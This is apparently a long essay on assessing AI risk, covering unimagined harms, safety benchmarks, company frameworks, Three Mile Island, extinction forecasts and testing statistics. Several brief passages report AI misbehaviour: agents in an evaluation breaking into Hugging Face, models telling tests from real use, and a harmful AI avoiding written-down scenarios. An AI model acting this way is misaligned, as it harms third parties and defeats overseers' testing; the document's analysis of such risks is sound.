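A harm that nobody has listed is a different problem from a known harm whose frequency is unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to a patient, and clinical trials can narrow down the frequency. Medicine needed more than a century of work on vocabulary, diagnosis and reporting to reach that position. The most capable AI models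 may pose some harms that nobody has thought of, so nobody can begin to estimate their frequency.

The mathematical definition of probability requires specifying the possible events before assigning numbers to them. An assessor who distrusts a probability of 0.02 for a listed harm can collect more data, ask a second expert or work with a range. Nobody can do this for a harm missing from the risk register, so the problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not.

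*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that nobody can identify all the harms of language models in advance, because people put the models to uses that developers never chose and developers cannot explain particular outputs. It concludes that companies will at best manage the harms "already encountered". That conclusion goes too far, because companies can also prepare for harms that have not happened. In 2025, several companies tested their models for help with biological weapons without waiting for an attack. Many other harms can be imagined before they happen, and assessors can identify more of them.

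In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI developers' safety arguments with established safety engineering, which always begins by identifying hazards. They find it unclear which hazards a frontier AI developer should identify, and they ask who should decide.

### A model of what the list leaves out

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that have not happened but that somebody has imagined and written down, and those that nobody has imagined, which they describe with a Latin phrase meaning "known to God alone". In their model, events can move from unimagined to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but never back, because they assume that nobody forgets.

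The mathematics comes from insurance. Suppose that catastrophes of one kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that each causes a loss of random size Z. If N of them happen to occur over some period, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Insurers call this a compound Poisson process. "Poisson" here means that the events arrive independently, so a quiet decade doesn't change the chance of another event. The expected loss per year is λ multiplied by the average size of a loss, which is the formula of probability times severity. Losses from different kinds of event add up, so the total risk is the sum of three such processes, one each for observed, imagined and unimagined events. Assessors can estimate the observed part from records and the imagined part from judgement, but they have no figure for the unimagined part.

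Some invented figures show what this does to the total. Losses are in millions of euros.

| Events | Frequency per year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| On no register | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |
| All | 0.03 | | 1.2 |

The assessors report an expected loss of €0.2 million a year, which is one sixth of the true figure. Yet the register would look good to anyone who checked it against experience, because over the long run two out of three events would be on it. In any decade there is a 90% chance that no unlisted event happens.

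Assessors will overestimate some of the harms they list and underestimate others, and these errors may partly cancel, but leaving out a harm can only make the total too small. Better work on the listed harms does not correct for the omissions. If the company halves the frequency of every listed event, its register will show a 50% fall in risk, while the real expected loss will have fallen by about 8%.

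No real assessor could fill in the second row of this table, so the example shows the direction of the error but not its size. An assessor could add a row called "anything else" and estimate its frequency by counting how often similar products have caused unexpected harm. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Such a row is a good reason to keep money in reserve or invest in general measures that help people recover from whatever happens, but nobody can design a specific safeguard against a harm they haven't identified.

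### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want people to imagine catastrophes faster than they occur. They argue against the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating losses from events that have never happened. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate what they would pay if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the south-west. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for injured workers.

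"Dark speculation" would turn this into a routine for AI. An agency, such as a government office, non-profit or insurer, writes one detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates its likelihood and cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the scenario and the new total, and then writes another.

The detail matters because underwriters cannot price "AI causes a disaster", but they can work with a time, a place and a sequence of steps. The sequence also shows where somebody could have intervened. One example describes a terrorist who gets help from an AI model in preparing a chemical attack on a subway, then examines what would have changed if someone had been monitoring requests to the model.

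Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to restrain alarm. A writer can always make a story more terrible, and one inflated scenario might raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology. Underwriters who didn't help write the scenario can give it a probability close to zero. However, the paper concedes that if the underwriters share the writers' fears, an analyst who never heard the story may make the better decision.

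The central result concerns an analyst who does not speculate in this organised way but may notice some of the imagined dangers anyway. Call the share that this analyst notices π. Compared with the speculators, the analyst underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly rate of the imagined events and ξ is their average loss. To see what the formula covers, return to the invented figures and suppose that scenario writers discover half of the unlisted risk, worth €0.5 million a year. An analyst with a π of 0.2 picks up €0.1 million of this. The analyst's total is then €0.3 million, the speculators' total is €0.7 million, and the truth is still €1.2 million. The formula gives the €0.4 million between the first two totals. It does not cover the €0.5 million that everybody has missed.

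The proof shows that speculators miss less than other analysts if their figures are sound. It allows for mistakes by the underwriters but assumes that these average out to zero. Nothing in the procedure checks this assumption, because the catastrophes have not happened. The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal, since the Treasury asked insurers how much the attack would cost them but not how likely it was. The proposal also requires underwriters to estimate that probability, which is harder.

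Carpenter and colleagues list many of the other difficulties themselves. Writers tend to imagine things that resemble what they already know. The model treats events as independent, but real catastrophes set each other off, as when damage to a power grid spreads to transport and finance. Criminals could read the published scenarios. An AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions that humans had written about, which is a reason to keep some scenarios secret, although secrecy makes them harder to pool. They add in a footnote that people who have speculated diligently may become overconfident and underestimate how much they have not imagined.

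The method also excludes slow harms by design. It covers only sudden jumps in loss, so it would miss a slow shift in voters' beliefs, as would OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. The paper does not test the procedure on AI, and says that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

### What safety benchmarks look for

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark can serve as a kind of list, because it covers what its designers decided to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks to find out which kinds of risk they cover.

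The researchers searched the proceedings of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers, then coded the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to make sure. Two authors first coded ten items independently and discussed their disagreements. For the full set, one author coded each benchmark and another checked the result.

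They sorted the benchmarks by whether AI safety testers are aware of a risk and whether anybody understands it, in the sense of having evidence about how it arises.

| Category | Definition | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Testers are aware of the risk and understand it | Toxic text in response to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Testers expect the risk but do not know what form it will take | A search for new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
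| Unknown knowns | Researchers elsewhere have documented the risk, but safety testers overlook it | Failure on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the behaviour | Herding among several interacting models | 2 |

These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. An assessor who knows that a model sometimes produces toxic text, but not how often users will see it, would ordinarily call that a known unknown. Yu and colleagues count it as a known known, because testers have documented the failure and have a procedure for measuring it. The figure of 170, or 81%, therefore does not mean that testers understand and can manage 81% of their subject.

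The figure of two partly reflects the nature of benchmarks. It is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of, and once an open-ended experiment turns up a new behaviour, the next team can test for it deliberately. But designers could leave more room for surprise than most do. One of the two exceptions used language models to write large numbers of new test questions, and so turned up behaviour it was not designed to find. By contrast, 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed data, and 143 test a single exchange with an isolated model, which rules out detecting anything that emerges over a long conversation or between several systems. Only 72 are explicit about the risks they leave out.

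The authors regard their counts as indicative because this kind of coding involves judgement and their sample was not random. Even so, closing the gap between 170 and 2 would take a great many coding errors.

Most of the benchmarks do not measure risk in the full sense, even for the harms they cover. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction in a principled way, by citing earlier research, an industry standard or an acceptable-use policy. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Nearly all (198) acknowledge some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer.

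A pass rate also leaves out how often people make a given kind of request. Yu and colleagues show this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. On one benchmark it refused 95% of hateful prompts and 81% of sexual ones, so it failed about four times as often on sexual prompts. But sexual requests were about 40 times as common as hateful ones in a large collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiply failure rate by prevalence and estimate that exposure to sexual content is about 170 times as high as exposure to hateful content. They warn that such collections are not representative and offer the result only as an order of magnitude.

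Harms that no list contains weaken the argument, often made, that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that in aviation nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. Its makers also have to show that they took steps to reduce danger throughout its design. A sound design decision can prevent accidents that nobody foresaw, while a test covers only what happens during the test.

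### Whether companies promise to look

Companies could also look for new harms without using benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

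One criterion was whether the company commits to a process for finding risks outside its existing categories. For instance, it could have testers attack a model with no particular harm in mind, which is called open-ended red-teaming. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and the chip maker NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the three described a process designed to find them.

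The overall scores were low too, ranging from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores this low are not inevitable, since a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework went further on new risks than any of the twelve. In it, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and admitted that the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

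Companies did somewhat better on watching for new risks after release. Meta scored 50% for describing regular workshops to think up new threats, and 75% for promising to design new tests for any it found. Stelling and colleagues note that this promise takes effect only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so Meta might miss a dangerous ability that falls short of this.

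A score of 0% means that a company has not promised to look for unlisted harms, but its staff may still be doing so. The researchers read only the frameworks and gave no credit for other publications, such as the 2022 research paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Still, written promises matter more now that California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, because a company can drop a search it never promised without violating its framework.

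A list can also omit a known harm because its likelihood is uncertain. Cohere, for example, left risks from autonomous or self-replicating models out of its framework because it found the research on their likelihood immature.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

AI is too new for anyone to say how much these lists have missed. Nuclear power is an older case, in which a serious accident soon followed a very thorough list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants.

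An appendix, *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), explains how the analysts built their list. An event tree begins with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system that ought to respond, according to whether the system works or fails. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that accident. They then added up the paths that ended in a melted core and got a total of about one chance in 20,000 per reactor per year.

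At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW, describes what followed. First the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the signals in the control room did not show this. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of an instrument reading, the operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing it. About half of the core melted, although very little radioactivity left the site.

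Rasmussen's analysts had foreseen much of what happened at Three Mile Island. They had found that small leaks and everyday disturbances added more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators worried about most. Their trees included a relief valve that opens and fails to close. They had also allowed for people forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance. In the accident, closed valves blocked the backup water supply for the first eight minutes.

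The 1975 Reactor Safety Study did not adequately allow for operators who misread the state of the plant and deliberately turn down a working safety system. It examined only two reactors in detail, neither of them made by Babcock & Wilcox, which built the one at Three Mile Island. It also left out sabotage.

The missing path affected the numbers. The analysts expected a small leak about once per thousand years of reactor operation. By 1979 American plants had accumulated a little over 400 such years, so a leak was no great surprise. The Presidential Commission on Three Mile Island concluded that, on the study's own figures, something like it should have been expected by then. But the study's figure for melted cores implies only about 0.02 of them over the same period. The analysts had listed the leak at a plausible frequency but missed the most important route from the leak to the damage.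 A single accident cannot establish the true frequency, but the error is in the direction one would expect from the invented figures.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis warned the regulators about gaps of this kind, telling them that no event tree can be complete in the mathematical sense. The group thought it enough for analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to the risk. That standard is sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it for harms they have not thought of. In the invented example, the omitted part was five sixths of the total, and nobody could have learned that from the register.

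### Unforeseen by whom?

An engineer had foreseen the missing path. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the crew found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was undamaged. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at a higher power could damage the fuel, and asked the company to send operators clearer instructions. The company had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident thirteen months later.

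Whether a harm is an unknown unknown therefore depends on whose knowledge one means. Rasmussen's team had not properly considered this sequence in 1975, at least one engineer at the manufacturer understood it by 1978, and the operators in Pennsylvania learned of it from the accident. The Uber manager who wrote to executives before the fatal crash in Tempe was in much the same position as Dunn. In such cases the organisation needs to pass warnings to people with the power and duty to act on them, rather than to imagine more harms.

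The five benchmarks in the "unknown knowns" category are more troubling than the two in the last row, because anyone can read what specialists in a neighbouring field have already written, while it may be nearly impossible to test for a harm that nobody has imagined.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. After an accident, investigators look for the memo that predicted it, but they have no reason to count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. A company that acted on every warning might never finish a product, so to judge how badly Babcock & Wilcox failed, we would need to know how many other warnings its managers received that year and how many of those deserved the same attention.

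Some surprises will remain however well people communicate. White and Lidskog (2022), in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that regulators should openly recognise this. Regulators need independent knowledge of how AI spreads through society and the economy, but they also need what the paper calls "social non-knowledge", an acceptance that AI systems are complex and may behave in ways people do not understand. White and Lidskog expect regulation that allows for this ignorance to be more modest and, in the end, more robust. Their argument goes against the usual practice of treating a gap in the list as something the next assessment will fill.

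A harm can also be foreseeable in outline but not in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

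The plausibility of a claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm depends on how the harm is described. Probably nobody had written down that these agents would attack this company in this month. But researchers had discussed for years whether a model might try to escape its developer's control, and Stelling and colleagues had praised OpenAI's own framework for separating out risks such as autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards. In negligence cases, American courts generally ask whether a harm of the same general kind was foreseeable, and do not require the defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. Under that test, a broad entry in a company's own framework could count against the company.

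The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will raise a similar question. The word "reasonably" should prevent a provider from escaping the duty by not looking for risks. It also gives the scenarios of Carpenter and colleagues a legal significance that their model leaves out. Once an agency had published a detailed account of some catastrophe, a company would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Regulators might welcome this, but a company's lawyers might advise its staff not to write such scenarios, even though the people who built a new model are often best placed to imagine what it could do.

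## Estimating probability: numbers with little data behind them

The formula needs a probability for each listed harm. The assessors in the hiring example wrote 0.2 for an outage and 0.02 for a data leak. The company could have based the first number on outages counted in its server logs, while the second may come from a diagram of its defences or an engineer's hunch, yet the two look equally reliable on the page. Some critics argue that the most influential probabilities in AI policy are hunches, and that readers forget this once a hunch is written as a decimal.

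### Where a probability can come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a causal model, or personal judgement.

A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. Statisticians call those drivers a reference class, and the estimate is less reliable the less they resemble the new customer. Someone has to decide whether "similar" means the same city, the same age or the same model of car. That choice might change the estimate by 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate.

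Frequencies are less useful for estimating the probability of events far larger than any on record. The blogger titotal illustrates this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In a dataset of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, deadlier attacks are rarer, and the decline follows a regular trend. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a three-in-a-billion chance of human extinction over the next fifty years. But the trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate extends it by a further factor of ten million. If the trend bends down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

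A causal model can give a probability for something that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. This works because the physics of asteroids and dust is well understood. The Reactor Safety Study applied a causal model to nuclear reactors, which have human operators, and did not anticipate what the operators at Three Mile Island would do.

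Without suitable records or a reliable theory, probability estimates must rest on judgement. Forecasters who cannot explain a number may still have earned trust through accurate past forecasts. Those forecasts must be similar to the current one and numerous enough that luck is unlikely to explain their accuracy.

### Forecasting human extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI fail on all three counts. People have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which is most of what the forecaster needs to know. The theories are no better. Several researchers have estimated the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Even if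 they are right, their estimates don't show whether people could control the result.

The remaining way to estimate the probability is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting events such as wars and elections. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

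| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer instead of quantitative models.

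The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal quotes a survey by the same institute in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

A good record on other questions does not show which forecaster's estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and each difference worsens the second forecaster's score only slightly. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under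 one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

Scoring is more useful than this example suggests, because the example mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Someone who suspects a forecaster of inflating small risks can score the rare events separately. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of a thousand independent events, about ten should have happened, and if only one did, the forecaster clearly overestimated the risks. But nobody has a thousand events that resemble human extinction from AI, so the missing track record is another form of the reference-class problem.

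Narayanan and Kapoor do not mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they object to governments using them as grounds for restricting people's freedom, since a liberal state owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people could not reject. They are also wary of using the forecasts in cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, and almost any restriction seems minor by comparison. Officials who don't do this arithmetic may still misread the number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15% chance of doom as a sign of optimism.

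Defenders of forecasting reply that people who argue about policy make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". That word might mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. When 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely.

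Estimating probabilities can also help people find what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 10%. They also forecast whether an AI-assisted cyber-attack will black out a country within five years. The first person gives this a 1% chance and the second 80%. If the attack happens, the first person will be very surprised and might raise their estimate of catastrophe fiftyfold, while the second, who expected it, will hardly change theirs. The attack would bring their estimates closer together, and they could not have identified it as something to watch for by calling the risk "small" and "serious".

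Defenders add that forecasters can do well without a good reference class. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast stood at 34% a few days later, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. During those weeks, published commentary ranged from denial to President Biden's "distinct possibility". Nobody can tell from one invasion whether 70% was the right number, but a site with many forecasts can check whether events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

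This reply works for forecasts that can eventually be checked against outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it for AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a track record. But it does not make the tournament's 3% a justification for a law, because nobody will ever score that number, and the experts' reasons can be considered without it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their argument supports. They advise governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That forecast concerns the same unprecedented event and has no better data behind it. They also decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they say the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence about the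 size of the risk. If there is too little data to justify an estimate of 3%, there is also too little to justify calling the risk negligible.

### What a clean test record shows

Developers need not rely on judgement for everything, since they can run a system many times and count its failures. For the worst harms they hope to count none. Suppose that a model has a fixed probability p of failing each test and that the tests are independent. The probability of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 5%:

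(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 3,300. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A developer who wants to support a target of 1 in 10 million needs about 30 million tests without a failure.

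The model's true failure rate may be far below the bound. But if people send it a million requests a day, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with about 300 failures a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a usable recipe for a weapon.

Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. A developer learns little more from ten thousand rewordings of one question than from the question itself. Attackers search for a request that works rather than sending requests at random. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its behaviour in tests may not carry over at all. The second International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly make this distinction. For the same reasons, a benchmark's pass rate is not the probability that the model will behave well in use.

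Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treated the other risks numerically, but they showed that testing could not verify such a low failure rate.

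They imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for a thousand hours without failure can justify even odds that it will run for another thousand without failure. To justify the same odds for a billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

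AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A large company may well be able to run thirty million short exchanges. Making those exchanges resemble real use is much harder, and someone or something has to check them. A checker that raised a false alarm once in a thousand exchanges would raise 30,000 false alarms, and one that missed real failures would make the failure rate look lower than it was.

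Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In test data from a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. The program became less than four times as reliable, but the testers had to increase its total running time nearly twelvefold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is another long run without failures.

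A developer might instead argue that its next model will be safe because its last ten were. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten models that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, which is doubtful when developers release models because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

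Testing can still find common failures. A failure that occurs once in twenty tries will almost certainly appear within a hundred tests. Testing is limited for rare failures, and this matters because frontier safety frameworks are mostly about harms that would be unacceptable even if rare. To be confident about those harms, a developer needs other evidence. Engineers in older fields can point to simple designs, small changes from one generation to the next and a built-in margin of strength. Littlewood and Strigini found that these arguments worked less well for ordinary software than for bridges, and large AI models are neither simple nor slow to change.

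### Randomness and ignorance

Part of the trouble may be that one word is used for several things. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) separates randomness from ignorance. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. When people roll a familiar die, the result is random. If they have not seen all the die's faces, they are also ignorant of what is on them.

Suppose a player has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls *belief*. Two faces are blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. A player who has to give a single probability might assume that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones and answer 1/3.

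The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. In ordinary probability, any probability not given to a claim goes to its negation, but a lack of evidence for a claim is often not evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the jury has 80% belief in his guilt but not 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence either way.

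Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the corresponding probability is C/(C + N). The table shows two experts who would both give a probability of 25%.

| | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
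|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

The first expert claims to understand the matter completely and thinks catastrophe depends on chance, with the same odds as two tossed coins both landing heads. The second knows almost nothing and has seen slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it. A government that believed the first expert would gain little from more research, while one that believed the second should probably start with research. A little new evidence could also change the second expert's 25% a lot. If it raised C from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would double to 50%, although the expert would still be more than 99% ignorant.

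In one study, a group of forecasters concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the case against it and how much they did not know. The sceptics' numbers could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], where the three values are belief in catastrophe, belief against it and uncertainty. This is mathematically possible, but Lohn doubts it happened. The concerned group gave weight to cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics to how slowly sweeping changes tend to happen, so they probably differed about the evidence too. Nobody asked the forecasters how much they did not know, so we can't work out how much of the gap is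 due to ignorance.

The ambiguity gets worse when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts give 15% and 20% as their estimates for catastrophe. If they are expressing ignorance about the remaining percentage, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, because each has some evidence for it and neither has any against it. If they are assigning the remaining percentage to no catastrophe, a standard rule gives 0.042, because each now has strong evidence against it. Another rule for the second case gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always right and that some give paradoxical results.

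Belief and plausibility have drawbacks too. Experts still have to invent the numbers, and they have had less practice with these than with probabilities. Plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, since it is close to 1 for any harm that nobody has studied. If a forecaster repeatedly says 70%, we can check how often the events happen, but no outcome could show that a plausibility of 0.997 was wrong. The most useful part of Lohn's proposal is also the simplest, which is that policymakers should still ask for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

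### Quantitative models of AI misuse

Lohn thinks that ordinary probability often works for cyber-attacks, which are common enough for statistics and proceed by steps that analysts can follow. They are therefore a good place to try replacing hunches with quantitative models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks. The team objects that those frameworks respond to what an AI model can do without estimating the harm that would follow, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

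The work builds on a smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which followed a criminal group from a deceptive email to a theft from a large corporation. One companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), draws on older safety-critical industries for ways to trace a path to harm. Another, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

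One of the nine models concerns ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand money. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and the victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The first step is to estimate how much damage the attackers would do each year without help from AI.

| Input | Best guess | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
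| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | a separate range for each step |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The expected loss is about $102 million a year, which is the number of groups multiplied by the attempts per group, the chance of success and the cost of an attack.

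Murray and colleagues reached the figure of ten groups by starting with about 700 criminals or gangs who rent ransomware from its makers, a partly assumed total. They treated about 200 of these as groups of the right size and assumed that 40% attack firms of this kind. They then used published figures for the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that break in through software flaws (29%). They had three estimates of the number of attempts (150, 350 and 400) and chose 200 because they trusted the lowest estimate most.

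The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as breaking in (60%) and spreading through the network (65%). Multiplying probabilities in this way can easily go wrong. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by asking for the probability of each step given success in the one before.

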